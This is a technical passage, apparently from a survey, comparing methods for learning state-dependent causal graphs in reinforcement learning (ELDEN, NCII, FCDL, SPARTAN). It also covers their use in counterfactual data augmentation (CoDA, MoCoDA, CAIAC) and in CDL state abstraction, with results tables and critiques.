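Hu and colleagues compared several scores with the true links in three environments. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the chance that a score ranks a random true link above a random absent one (guessing gives 0.5). The second is the F1 score at the best possible threshold. The leave-one-out ratio is the quantity CDL averages to test a global link, computed here for a single transition.

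| Score for a link | Thawing food | Washing a car | Robot kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial derivative (ELDEN) | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.25 |
| Leave-one-out ratio | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.28 |
| Attention weight | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.22 |
| State-dependent input mask | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.08 |

ELDEN ranks the links best in every environment, but another score has a higher F1 in each. ELDEN more clearly beats the leave-one-out ratio on computation, since the ratio takes N times as much for N objects. No method identified the links well in the kitchen environment.

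The results also depend on tuning. Without the penalty, ELDEN's ranking score fell to 0.57 and 0.54 in the first two environments, and with neither the penalty nor Mixup, it was slightly worse than guessing. The best λ was ten times smaller in the car-washing environment than in the thawing one, and ten times smaller again in the kitchen. ELDEN rewards an agent for reaching states where several trained models disagree about the links, and Hu and colleagues found that a bad choice of ε could make learning from this reward fail completely.

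### Removing an object

Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, replace the small change with a drastic one. In their definition, a red ball is interacting with a blue ball if the blue ball's actual movement would have had a different probability had the red ball not existed. Their method, NCII (Null Counterfactual Interaction Inference), trains a dynamics model whose mask can remove objects, and reports an interaction if

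log p̂(s′ⱼ | all objects) − log p̂(s′ⱼ | object i absent) > ε

This resembles the leave-one-out ratio, but removing an object is different from withholding its state from the model. Suppose the blue ball is equally likely to be hit or to roll straight on, given the state of everything except the red ball. A model without the red ball's state as input gives each outcome a probability of one half. With that state as input, it gives the actual outcome a probability of one, so the leave-one-out ratio is one bit whether the red ball hits or misses. A model of a table with no red ball, by contrast, gives a probability of one to the blue ball rolling straight on. NCII's difference is therefore zero for a miss and large for a hit, and a local graph needs to distinguish these two cases.

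To learn what happens without an object, the model needs examples in which the object is missing. NCII's basic version assumes that training episodes differ in which objects they contain. Even then, some combinations will be unfamiliar, and the model may give the true outcome a low probability only because of that. The test would wrongly count this as an interaction. Chuck and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the test's results from the state and action. They alternate between training this network and further training the dynamics model, masked using the network's output. The second network also returns all the links at once, whereas the test needs a separate comparison for each pair.

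They compared NCII with four other methods. JACI is an earlier method by some of the same researchers. The gradient method follows ELDEN, and the attention method follows Pitis and colleagues. Neural Contextual Decomposition (NCD), from 2023, trains an auxiliary network to infer local independence for each sample. The figures are error rates on test data in which half the cases are interactions, so random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. NCII's figures are for the first of two network designs, which gave broadly similar results.

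| Environment | NCII | JACI | Gradient | Attention | NCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear system, size 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 22.1 |
| Random linear system, size 6 | 25.1 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 35.4 | 31.1 |
| Spriteworld, 2 objects | 4.5 | 15.3 | 13.7 | 28.6 | 25.3 |
| Spriteworld, 6 objects | 7.4 | 30.6 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 16.0 |
| Air hockey | 11.3 | 16.9 | 47.5 | 39.8 | 14.3 |
| Robot pushing a block | 5.1 | 6.2 | 40.9 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
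| Robot kitchen | 7.2 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 21.8 | 39.2 |

NCII has the lowest error in every row, though its lead over JACI is small for block pushing and within the margin of error for the larger random system. Attention looks much worse on Spriteworld here than in Pitis and colleagues' test. One reason may be that their test counted links that are easy to find, such as each shape's link to its own next state.

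The balanced test data make every method look more reliable than it would be where interactions are rare. Suppose that only 3% of cases were interactions, as in ELDEN's environments, and that NCII were wrong 5.1% of the time on both interactions and non-interactions. In every 100 cases, it would correctly report about 2.8 interactions and falsely report about 4.9, so little more than a third of the interactions it reported would be real. That may still be accurate enough for Chuck and colleagues, who aim to select the episodes from which an agent can learn to reach goals.

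Only the random linear systems included episodes in which objects were actually missing. In the physical environments, Chuck and colleagues simulated the absences with a model. Absence is also harder to define for some variables, such as the temperature of a room, than for objects, such as a red ball on a table. And removing one object at a time misses redundant causes. If either of two blocks could hold up a third, removing one changes nothing, so the test detects neither as a cause.

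### One graph for each group of states

All these estimators produce a fresh graph for each state. Hwang and colleagues' method, Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning (FCDL), instead sorts states and actions into K groups and learns one graph per group. Ideally, each group would correspond to a context, such as "door closed". The grouping and the graphs together should maximise the score

E[ log p̂(s′ | s, a; G) − λ × (number of links in G) ]

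where G is the graph of the group to which (s, a) belongs.

This is the penalised likelihood from the global case, except that a link is penalised only in the groups that use it. The obstacle in the earlier example improves the prediction by one bit in one step out of a thousand, so its link stays in a global graph only if λ is below 0.001 bits. If a separate group contains just the steps in which the obstacle matters, the penalty and the benefit both apply only there, and the link stays if λ is below one bit. The same λ can then keep this link and remove useless links between objects that move all the time. This works only if the model learns to recognise the rare states.

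FCDL learns the groups with vector quantisation, a technique from image generation. An encoder network turns each state and action into a vector h. The method then finds the nearest of K learned vectors, called codes, and a decoder turns that code e into a probability for each possible link. FCDL draws a mask from these probabilities, using the Gumbel method to pass gradients through the draw, and the dynamics model predicts the next state from the inputs that the mask allows. The loss is

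−log p̂(s′ | s, a; mask) + λ × (number of links) + ‖sg[h] − e‖² + β‖h − sg[e]‖²

The operator sg treats its argument as a constant when computing gradients. The third term therefore moves the code towards the states assigned to it, and the fourth keeps the encoder's output near the code. Hwang and colleagues used 16 codes, λ = 0.001 and β = 0.25 in all their main experiments. The method learns a global graph if it has only one code. Training with two codes was often unstable because samples kept switching between them.

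### What the theorems guarantee

Hwang and colleagues prove that for any fixed grouping, the highest-scoring graphs are the true local graphs of the groups if λ is small enough. The reasoning is the same as for a global graph. An extra link increases the penalty without improving accuracy, while omitting a true link lowers the score because, when λ is small, the loss of accuracy outweighs the reduction in penalty. Besides the usual assumptions, the theorem requires a version of faithfulness that holds within every region, a network that can represent the true dynamics, and the exact expected score, which no finite dataset provides.

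A second theorem shows that if the environment has H contexts with different graphs and the number of codes K is at least H, the highest-scoring grouping recovers those contexts, though it may split a context across several codes. With fewer codes than contexts, the highest-scoring grouping is still the one whose graphs have the fewest links on average.

However, a method can find graphs with few links without finding a meaningful context. Suppose a door moves only when the robot pushes it, and the method splits the data according to whether the robot pushes. Within each group the action is constant, so neither graph needs a link from it. In the theory each group has its own predictor, so the split loses no accuracy and scores higher. The door still depends on the action, but only the grouping now reflects this. The theorem about contexts excludes this case by requiring every part of a context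 to have the same graph as the whole. But no context with a discrete parent can meet that requirement, because fixing the parent's value removes its link. Taken strictly, the theorem therefore does not cover the colour-changing chemical environment, one of the two kinds of environment in which Hwang and colleagues tested FCDL.

FCDL nevertheless found sensible groups there. In one version of the environment, each object's colour normally depends on all the earlier objects, but when the first object is red, only that object affects the others' colours. With four codes, FCDL assigned all the familiar states with a red first object to a single code, and that code's graph closely matched the true one. It also assigned most out-of-distribution states with a red first object to this code.

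The other environment, Magnetic, contains a robot arm, a ball and a box. The box attracts the ball only if both are red. When either is black, six links of the global graph are inactive. FCDL left out all six, while NCD included three of them for a state like those in training and failed completely when the box was in an unfamiliar place. FCDL's average structural Hamming distance from the true local graphs was lower than NCD's across a range of codebook sizes. With a single code, FCDL's distance was 6 in the non-magnetic context, one for each inactive link.

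Each of these tasks has only two contexts, but larger scenes can have many more. Five objects form ten pairs, and if each pair can be touching or not, there are up to 1,024 combinations, each with its own graph. Because each code describes the whole scene, every combination needs its own code, which soon becomes impractical as objects are added. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to scale because image generators commonly use codebooks with 512 or 1,024 codes, but they did not test it on a scene with many independent contacts.

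### Hard attention and the path penalty

Lei and colleagues modify the transformer's attention mechanism. Their model, SPARTAN, computes a query vector q and a key vector k for each token. For every pair of tokens, it opens a gate from token j to token i with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where σ is the logistic function. If the gate is closed, i receives nothing from j in that layer, however large the ordinary attention weight. The gates depend on the current state, so they can differ at every step.

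Closing the direct gate is not enough when there are several layers. Take a gripper, a cube and a ball. In the first layer the cube receives information from the gripper, and in the second the ball receives information from the cube. Neither layer has a gate from the gripper to the ball, yet the ball's prediction can depend on the gripper. SPARTAN accounts for this by counting paths. If A₁ and A₂ are the tables of open gates in the two layers and I is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping its own information, the path matrix is

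(A₂ + I)(A₁ + I) = A₂A₁ + A₂ + A₁ + I

The product A₂A₁ contains the route from gripper to cube to ball. SPARTAN identifies a link wherever the path matrix has an entry of at least one. During training, it penalises the expected total number of paths, which can exceed the number of links. For example, if the gate from the cube to the ball is open in both layers and no others are, there are two paths for one link. The penalty therefore also discourages duplicate routes.

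A fixed penalty proved hard to set, and when it was too strong the model closed every gate. SPARTAN therefore minimises the number of paths on the condition that the prediction loss stays at or below a target τ, which is the loss of a fully connected model. It does this with the objective

E[number of paths] + λ(E[prediction loss] − τ)

and adjusts λ automatically, raising it while the loss is above the target and lowering it once the loss is below. Training starts with a high λ, so the model first learns to predict and only then starts closing gates. This schedule may matter a great deal. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a state-dependent input mask with an ordinary sparsity penalty did no better than guessing.

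Lei and colleagues measured the structural Hamming distance (lower is better) between the learned and true local graphs in two simulated environments, Interventional Pong, which has two paddles, a ball and a score, and CREATE, in which balls interact with a wall, a ladder and a cannon. They also used real driving data from Waymo, labeled by people who judged which vehicles affected a central car.

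| Method | Interventional Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Thresholded attention | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| Global graph | 5.42 | 8.77 | not applicable |

The gap between SPARTAN and thresholded attention is convincing because the comparison favoured thresholded attention. Lei and colleagues chose the attention threshold that gave the lowest distance from the true graphs, which nobody could do in practice. Both models are also transformers with similar prediction errors (in Pong, 8.60 for SPARTAN and 8.83 for the ordinary transformer), so SPARTAN learned more accurate graphs without making worse predictions.

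The comparison with a global graph is harder to interpret. In Pong, the true graph hardly changes over time because the paddles follow the ball continuously, so a global graph should do well. The global-graph baseline, a masked feed-forward network with a prediction error of 11.36, had a distance of 5.42, which suggests that it was also a weaker learner in general. CREATE tests local graphs better because its links change as the balls hit things. The global graph's distance there was 8.77.

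The traffic result shows that the approach can handle large scenes with varying numbers of objects, typically about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines. But Lei and colleagues call the human labels subjective and treat them only as a rough guide. In the simulated environments, the model received features computed from images, and the simulator marked which pixels belonged to which object.

### One graph per state or per context

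Hwang and colleagues object to inferring a graph for each state. They argue that nobody can tell when such a graph applies, that the inferred links often vary within a single context, and that the estimator overfits to its training data. A codebook makes similar states share a graph, and a user can check which states belong to each code.

Their experiments support this argument against NCD, the only method they tested that infers a graph for each sample. But Chuck and colleagues' results suggest that NCD does not reliably represent the approach. NCD was close to NCII in air hockey but no better than guessing when a robot pushed a block. NCII, which also infers a graph for each state, was wrong only 5.1% of the time on the same block-pushing data. NCD's failures may therefore be better explained by flaws specific to NCD than by the approach. Chuck and colleagues did not test FCDL or SPARTAN,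 and neither of those papers includes the other's method, so no direct comparison shows whether the approach is at fault.

Both approaches have to learn a state's graph from similar states, because a single transition shows only one outcome and cannot reveal its own graph. A codebook allows only K possible graphs, while a network that produces a graph for each state has no such limit. The limit helps when an environment has a few distinct modes, such as magnetic and non-magnetic, but hurts when many pairs of objects can touch independently. SPARTAN handles the second case by setting each gate separately.

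Inferring the links separately for each state comes with no guarantee of finding the true ones. Lei and colleagues build on earlier work that has a guarantee, but make no claim about when their method would identify the true local graphs in scenes whose objects vary. They do argue informally that the model with the lowest loss should contain exactly the true links, and Hwang and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed grouping.

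That argument has a gap. Suppose a lamp is on whenever its switch is on. The model could open the gate from the switch to the lamp only when the switch is on, and predict "off" whenever the gate is closed. Its predictions would be perfect, and it would use fewer paths than a model that always kept the gate open. But the gate's position already carries information about the switch. The learned graph would show the lamp depending on the switch only when the switch is on, although flipping the switch changes the lamp in either state. The door and the robot's push in FCDL have the same problem. A penalty on links can favor a model that moves a dependence into the rule that selects the graph, so a sparse local graph is not necessarily correct.

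### A graph for each possible action

The active links can depend on the action as well as the state. If a robot pushes a red block into a blue one, the push activates a link from the gripper to the red block and another from the red block to the blue one. If the robot grasped the red block instead, a grasping contact would replace the pushing contact, and the blocks might never collide. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) therefore generates a separate graph for each candidate action, along with a strength for each link.

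FCDL's groups also depend on the action. WhatIf adds a way to compare actions in exactly the same physical situation. It first uses the observed movement to infer hidden properties, such as mass and friction, and the random disturbance in that step. It then keeps these fixed, changes the action and generates a new graph. An object with no incoming links under either action keeps its observed next state exactly. This prevents errors elsewhere from spreading to that object, but if the model misses a link to it, the model predicts with no uncertainty that the action made no difference to it.

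Yang and colleagues prove that ordinary data cannot fully determine such comparisons. Let U be random noise with a standard normal distribution. In one possible world, the outcome is U whichever of two actions the robot takes. In another, it is U after the first action and −U after the second. The choice of action never changes the outcome in the first world but almost always does in the second. Yet each action produces the same distribution of outcomes in both worlds, and the robot cannot take both actions at the same moment, so no amount of recorded experience can distinguish the two. WhatIf resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the action affects the outcome only through the graph and that everything else stays the same.

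This limit applies to any claim that an object made a difference on one particular occasion in a random environment. NCII mostly avoids it by comparing the probability of an outcome with and without the object, which doesn't require knowing what would have happened on that occasion. In a simulator, researchers can go further by copying a state and running two actions with the same random numbers. Yang and colleagues plan to check WhatIf's predictions this way and to compare its graphs with the simulator's record of contacts, but they have not yet reported results.

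## Generating training data by recombining independent parts

An agent can create new experience by combining the recorded movements of parts that do not affect each other, such as the two doors and the two robot arms described earlier. Pitis and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Counterfactual Data Augmentation (CoDA), in 2020. CoDA needs a local graph of which parts interact, but it does not need to predict how anything moves, because it uses only recorded movements.

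### How CoDA builds a transition

CoDA starts with two recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. It then does the following:

1. Compute a local mask for each transition, for example by thresholding attention.
2. Divide each local graph into disconnected components, which are groups of variables with no links between them.
3. Pick a component, or several together, that is separate from everything else in both transitions.
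4. Copy the first transition, but take this component's current values, next values and any part of the action that belongs to it from the second.
5. Compute the mask again for the new state and action, and keep the result only if the component is still separate.

The last step removes combinations in which the parts would have interacted. Suppose that in one recording a red ball rolls through the middle of a table while a blue one sits in a corner, and in another the blue ball rolls through the middle while the red one sits in a corner. Each ball is a separate component in both recordings. Combining the two movements puts both balls in the middle, where they would collide, but the copied next positions show them passing through each other. The new mask should link the balls, so CoDA discards the transition.

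If n transitions all have the same m components, each component can come from any of the n transitions, which gives nᵐ combinations. A thousand transitions with three independent balls give a billion, including the original thousand. This is an upper limit, since the last step rejects some of them. The new data contain no new movements of any single ball, only new combinations of them. From these the agent can learn, for example, that the right way to hit the red ball does not depend on where a distant blue ball is.

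Rewards need separate treatment because they can depend on the whole state. The agent must label each new transition using a reward function it either knows or has learned.

Hindsight goal relabelling, an older technique, is a special case of CoDA. If a robot tries to push a block into a corner but leaves it in the middle of the table, the agent can relabel the attempt as a success at reaching the middle. This works because the goal stays the same during a step and has no effect on the physics once the action is fixed. The goal is therefore a separate component in every state, and replacing it with another goal always gives a transition that the dynamics allow.

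### Same links, different mechanism

The two rooms in the previous section, one with an icy floor, show how a swap can fail even when every mask is correct. Suppose the state records whether the floor is icy, and a pushed box slides a metre on ice but only ten centimetres on a dry floor. Since neither room's local graph has a link from the floor to the box, CoDA treats the floor and the box as separate components. If it exchanges the floors, it creates a transition in which the box slides a metre on a dry floor. Recomputing the mask does not help, because the new state's local graph also lacks that link.

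So the masks must match, and each component must also follow the same mechanism in both original transitions and in the new one. Pitis and colleagues add this second condition, but their algorithm does not test it. They estimate the masks with a single network for all states, and this network is not guaranteed to learn to use the floor when predicting the box.

A missing link in the mask is worse than a false one because it can lead to physically impossible training data, while a false link only prevents a valid swap. A user of CoDA should therefore prefer masks with too many links to masks with too few. The F1 score, used in many of the previous section's comparisons, does not reflect this preference because it weights precision and recall equally.

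### Fewer interactions in the data

CoDA can swap two colliding balls together as one component, but it cannot create a new collision. If everything in a transition interacts, CoDA has nothing to swap. Augmentation therefore makes interactions rarer in the training data. Suppose everything interacts in 10 of 100 recorded transitions, and CoDA adds 700 new ones made from the other 90. The share of transitions in which everything interacts falls from 10% to 1.25%. Pitis and colleagues limit this bias by adjusting the ratio of real to synthetic data.

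The transitions that become rarer may be the most useful. Chuck and colleagues point out that hindsight relabelling gives high rewards to episodes in which the robot never touches the block, because the relabelled goal is wherever the block already was. Their method, HInt, keeps only relabelled episodes in which the agent's actions affected the target object. In their tests, agents using HInt learned up to four times as efficiently as those using ordinary relabelling.

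### CoDA's results

The clearest test used a version of Pong with three objects (two paddles and a ball). Pitis and colleagues recorded datasets from a trained policy with added noise, then trained new agents on them without further access to the game. For comparison, the model-based method MBPO generated new transitions with an ensemble of seven dense dynamics models. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs.

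| Real transitions | Real data only | With MBPO | With CoDA, 1 synthetic per real | With CoDA, 3 synthetic per real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| 75,000 | 43.2 | 46.0 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| 150,000 | 77.4 | 72.6 | 82.2 | 85.8 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

Pitis and colleagues describe the benefit of CoDA as roughly equal to doubling the data. At the smallest dataset size it was closer to tripling, since 25,000 transitions with CoDA did as well as 75,000 without it. The gain is still tiny compared with the number of possible combinations, which is about 16 trillion for 25,000 transitions with three components each. Most of these combinations presumably teach the agent nothing it could not learn from a few of them. Training with five synthetic transitions per real one did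 slightly worse than training with three at every dataset size in the table.

CoDA's advantage at the largest size is harder to explain by the amount of data alone. Going from 150,000 to 250,000 real transitions barely helped, yet CoDA did better than both with only 100,000 real transitions. One likely reason is that a single policy keeps producing the same combinations of paddle and ball positions, while CoDA adds new ones.

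In Spriteworld, the agent had to move between one and four colliding shapes to fixed targets while it continued to collect data. CoDA made its dataset about eight times larger. Agents using the simulator's true mask always learned fastest, and those using a mask learned by a transformer came second, well behind. When Pitis and colleagues used the same transformer to predict new transitions directly, the agent did poorly, because the transformer was accurate enough to indicate which shapes interacted but not to simulate them.

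CoDA also roughly doubled the learning speed of robot arms in two tasks, pushing a block and sliding two pucks, compared with hindsight relabelling alone. These results don't test learned masks, because the masks came from the hand-written 10 cm rule described earlier. For the block-pushing task, Pitis and colleagues also had to delete the block's position relative to the gripper from the state, because a variable that describes two objects at once prevents either from being swapped into another transition independently.

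### MoCoDA: new combinations, predicted outcomes

CoDA cannot separate two variables that share a parent. Suppose a robot uses one hook to sweep a red box and a blue box across a table. The hook affects both boxes, so all three belong to one component, and CoDA cannot give the blue box a new position even if the boxes never touch.

Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, solve this by predicting the outcome instead of copying it. Let h be the state of the hook together with the action that moves it, and let r and b be the states of the boxes. The red box's parents are h and r, and the blue box's are h and b. MoCoDA samples

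p(h, r) × p(b | h)

with both terms estimated from the data. Every pair (h, r) and (h, b) is then of a familiar kind, although the three values may never have occurred together. Among all the distributions that preserve both pairs, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no other relationship between the boxes. A factored dynamics model then predicts each box from its own parents. CoDA is the special case in which no parents overlap and recorded outcomes take the place of the model's predictions.

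The method relies on the factored model being accurate for unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. The theoretical argument for this compares how many samples different models need. Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions in a finite environment. The standard bound for a dense model is proportional to |S|²|A|. If the dynamics split into k mechanisms in each of m regions, the corresponding bound for a factored model is proportional to

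m k² (|S|²|A| / m²)^(1/k)

Both bounds have the same logarithmic factor and depend on the required accuracy in the same way. If |S|²|A| is 10¹², four mechanisms and a single region reduce it to 16,000. The factored model therefore has to be accurate for many states that are not in its training data.

The saving shrinks as the number of regions grows. There are 2^(k²) possible graphs from k variables to k variables, because each variable can have any of 2ᵏ sets of parents. Pitis and colleagues give the number as k2ᵏ, which is too low. For four variables, their formula gives 64 graphs instead of 65,536. Most environments will use only a fraction of the possible graphs, but the argument is weaker than the paper suggests for scenes with many kinds of interaction. MoCoDA also assumes that no two regions have the same graph, which excludes the icy room. Pitis and colleagues suggest using a hidden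 variable to distinguish such regions, but leave this to future work.

MoCoDA was tested in a square arena where the horizontal and vertical parts of an action each affect only their own coordinate, except in the top-right quarter. The recorded paths ran from left to right or from bottom to top. On data like these paths, a dense model had the lowest squared error, 0.0014 against 0.0023 for the locally factored model. On MoCoDA's new combinations, the factored model had the lower error, 0.0033 against 0.0095 for the dense model.

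The agent's task was to cross the arena diagonally, which no recorded path did. When trained with TD3-BC, a standard algorithm for learning from fixed datasets, the agent took an average of 40.0 steps using the recorded data alone, 21.4 with CoDA, and 21.0 with MoCoDA. MoCoDA's learned model therefore added almost nothing in this simple environment.

The second task was harder. The recordings showed the robot sweeping exactly one of two boxes to the side of a table, and the agent had to sweep both to the same side. These are the success rates with TD3-BC, in percent, averaged over three runs:

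| Training data | Factored model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New combinations | 38.7 | 29.3 |
| New combinations, evenly spread box positions | 84.0 | 26.0 |

The choice of model doesn't affect the first row, which involves no generated data. Spreading out the box positions corrects an imbalance that recombination makes worse. If each of four independent parts has an unusual value in 10% of the data, all four are unusual together in only one new transition in 10,000. The correction required knowing that the final task concerned the positions of both boxes. It more than doubled success with the factored model but did not help with the dense one, presumably because the dense model predicted poorly where the correction put more data. These results are good evidence for factored prediction, but not for learning the graph, since the method was given the mask.

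### Swapping only what the agent does not affect

*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAIAC, a method that avoids learning most of the local graph. CAIAC measures how much the action in the current state influences each object's next state, and keeps together everything the agent affects. If the influence on an object is below a threshold, CAIAC may replace that object's current and next states with ones from another transition in which the object was also unaffected.

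This reduces the problem to finding the links from the action, but it assumes that objects rarely affect one another. A swap can also put an object in the robot's path. CAIAC does not check for this, because the check would apply its influence measure to unfamiliar states, where the measure may be wrong. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept that a small fraction of the new transitions may be impossible.

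The first experiment on CAIAC used a simulated kitchen with a spurious correlation in the training data. A cabinet was always open when the robot opened the microwave and always closed when it moved the kettle. At test time the cabinet was closed for both tasks. An agent trained without augmentation could move the kettle but failed to open the microwave. With CAIAC, it opened the microwave as reliably as it moved the kettle. With CoDA and a learned attention mask, it succeeded about a fifth of the time.

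They then used the full set of kitchen demonstrations and placed other objects in unfamiliar states at random:

| Task | CAIAC | CoDA | No augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 81% | 18% | 7% |
| Microwave | 75% | 7% | 1% |
| Bottom burner | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Sliding cabinet | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| Light switch | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hinged cabinet | 0% | 0% | 0% |

According to the text, the improvement is significant on six of seven tasks, but the table lists only six tasks, and the improvement over CoDA is clear only on the first three. Every demonstration began with the microwave (60%), the kettle (30%) or the burner (10%), so the robot did the other three tasks only after its arm had moved. The method failed on those tasks because the test started each one from the robot's initial position, and recombining objects cannot create arm movements that are missing from the demonstrations.

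CoDA's poor results come mainly from its mask. The transformer's attention missed even the effect of the action on the robot itself, so CoDA combined parts that were not independent. It did the same when a robot pushed two cubes, and made learning worse there, although Pitis and colleagues had reported good results on a similar task using their distance rule. CAIAC helped with a fifth of the dataset but not with the full dataset, which already covered enough combinations.

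CAIAC needed extra recordings of random actions in the kitchen so that its model could learn what the action affected. Adding such data may not be possible when a dataset is truly fixed. Armengol Urpí and colleagues gave the same recordings to CoDA, and they chose every method's threshold by how well the trained agents performed. In the first kitchen experiment, agents performed well when synthetic data made up 90% of each training batch, but performance fell and became erratic with no real data.

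### Recombination in newer work

When robots learn from images, a swap also has to produce a realistic picture. *RoCoDA* (Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulator to render the new scene. It divides each demonstration wherever the gripper opens or closes, and uses a separate causal graph for each phase to decide which objects can come from another demonstration. It also moves objects to new positions and adjusts the robot's path to match, discarding attempts that fail. The simulator does some of what a learned mask would otherwise do, but the approach requires a good simulator.

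*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) swaps state variables that have no causal link to the reward. This is a weaker condition than CoDA's. For example, the reward for moving a block may depend only on the block's position, but the gripper still moves the block. Replacing the gripper's position while keeping the block's movement could produce a transition in which the block moves with nothing touching it.

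Researchers also use recombination to remove correlations from robot datasets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained π0, a large policy that follows written instructions, on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they asked for the second task from the first camera position, the robot often did the first task instead. Generating images of each task from the other camera position raised success on these mismatched cases from 20% to 55%. Adding a modest amount of real data instead, with a third object filmed from both positions, raised it to 75%. Swapping objects between scenes also reduced the robot's reliance on cues like camera position, but Xing and colleagues warn that image generation is resource-intensive and can introduce visual errors in large datasets.

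Swapping objects may also achieve little by itself. In *Pose6DAug* (2026), replacing objects in multi-camera robot recordings raised the success rate on hard objects from 9.4% to 13.8%. Rotating, moving and resizing the original objects instead raised it to 15.6%, and doing both raised it to 21.2%.

Generative models can replace swapping. In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, which produces data by gradually removing noise, on 14 tasks that combined different objects, obstacles and goals. The model then generated transitions for combinations it had not seen. For each new task, they trained a policy on the generated data, tested it in the simulator, and added the data to the model's training set only if the policy succeeded often enough. After four rounds, the best policy found for each of 32 unseen tasks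 succeeded 55% of the time on average.

This filter selects data by their usefulness, so it needs no mask, but it does need access to the environment. The model's own dependencies would have been of little use for CoDA because every part of the state depended on every other to some degree. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the relative positions in the state, the same kind of variable that Pitis and colleagues had to delete.

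*FaST* (Campa, Das and Das, 2026) aims to improve the quality of the recorded actions, which swapping objects leaves unchanged. It generates a state, draws ten possible actions and keeps the one with the highest estimated advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the usual behaviour in that state. Separate models then predict the next state and the reward. In simulated walking tasks with datasets of mediocre behaviour, agents trained on the generated data beat agents trained on the real data in 11 of 12 comparisons. The method failed on datasets that included expert behaviour, which Campa and colleagues attribute to poor advantage estimates. FaST uses no causal graph. It splits a transition by the chain rule of probability, which holds whether or not any variables are independent, and predicts the next state from the entire current state and action. It can therefore redraw an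 action without knowing which objects interact, but its dynamics model has no built-in protection against spurious correlations between objects.

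## Choosing which state variables to keep

An agent can also use a causal graph to find variables it can ignore. Leaving these variables out of the state produces a state abstraction, which treats two states as the same if they differ only in the omitted variables. The agent then has fewer inputs to learn from and fewer variables to predict when it plans. Some methods choose one set of variables for all tasks in an environment, while others choose a set for each task.

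### Variables the action can reach

CDL makes the choice once, from the dynamics graph alone. Wang and colleagues sort the state variables into three types:

- Controllable variables are descendants of the action, which means that the action can affect them directly or through other variables, over any number of steps.
- Action-relevant variables are ancestors of controllable variables but are not controllable themselves.
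- Action-irrelevant variables are all the others. CDL drops these.

Consider a room with five variables: a robot's hand, a door, an electric lock, the mains power and a clock. The action moves the hand, the hand pushes the door, the lock can hold the door shut, and the lock works only when the power is on. Apart from each variable's link to its own next value, the links are

action → hand → door ← lock ← power

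and the clock has none. The arrows lead forward from the action to the hand and the door, so these are controllable. They lead backward from the door to the lock and then to the power, which are action-relevant. The robot cannot change either, but it needs both to predict whether a push will open the door. Only the clock is left, so CDL drops it.

The remaining variables can be predicted without the clock because no kept variable has a dropped parent. Any parent of a controllable or action-relevant variable is also an ancestor of a controllable one, so CDL keeps it too. If c, r and i stand for the controllable, action-relevant and action-irrelevant variables, the transition probability splits into

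p(s′ | s, a) = p(c′ | c, r, a) × p(r′ | r) × p(i′ | r, i)

The first two factors do not contain i, so together they form a complete model of the kept variables.

In the robot-arm environment, this rule should keep 14 of the 23 variables. Eight describe the hand, the gripper and the movable cube, and six give the positions of two cubes that can get in the way. It should drop the nine coordinates of the drifting markers. For each new task, CDL keeps its dynamics model fixed and learns only to predict the reward from the kept variables. It then plans by sampling sequences of actions and searching around those with the highest predicted reward.

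CDL learned to lift a cube and stack it on another with less task experience than dense models that used the full state. Its advantage was smaller in two simpler tasks, moving the hand to a target and matching colours. The comparison is fair because all the models had already trained on the same large set of transitions, at least 1.8 million for the robot arm. That much initial training is easier to justify for an agent that will learn several tasks.

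### The effect of one wrong link

If the learned graph contains a false link from the clock to the lock, the clock becomes an ancestor of the door, so CDL keeps it. A false link from the hand to the clock also makes CDL keep the clock, because the clock then looks controllable. A false link from the power to the clock, however, does not affect the abstraction. One from the hand to the power makes both the power and the lock look controllable instead of action-relevant, but CDL keeps them either way.

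In the robot-arm environment, any of 207 possible false links would wrongly keep a marker coordinate in the abstraction. Of these, 126 run from a marker coordinate to one of the 14 variables that CDL should keep, and 81 run from the action or a controllable variable to a marker coordinate. If a method reported each false link with a probability of only 1%, independently of the others, it would have an 88% chance of keeping at least one marker coordinate.

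Trainable masks, the penalty-based alternative to CDL's test, learned the lifting and stacking tasks more slowly than CDL did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant variables that false links had kept in the abstraction. The masks' dynamics model also made worse predictions, which may explain part of the difference.

A missed link can be more serious because it can remove information the agent needs. Without the link from the lock to the door, CDL would drop both the lock and the power, and the door would seem to jam at random. However, a variable stays in the abstraction as long as one path connects it to a controllable variable, so the abstraction can be correct even if the graph lacks many links. This is why CDL still identified the hand, the gripper and the movable cube as controllable in the robot-arm environment, where it missed many links.

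The stacking task depends on this tolerance. The robot has to stack one cube on another that is fixed in place, and CDL keeps the fixed cube's position only because that cube sometimes blocks the arm. If CDL had missed all the links for these rare collisions, it would have dropped that position and could have learned the task only if the task supplied the position separately.

### When the reward depends on a dropped variable

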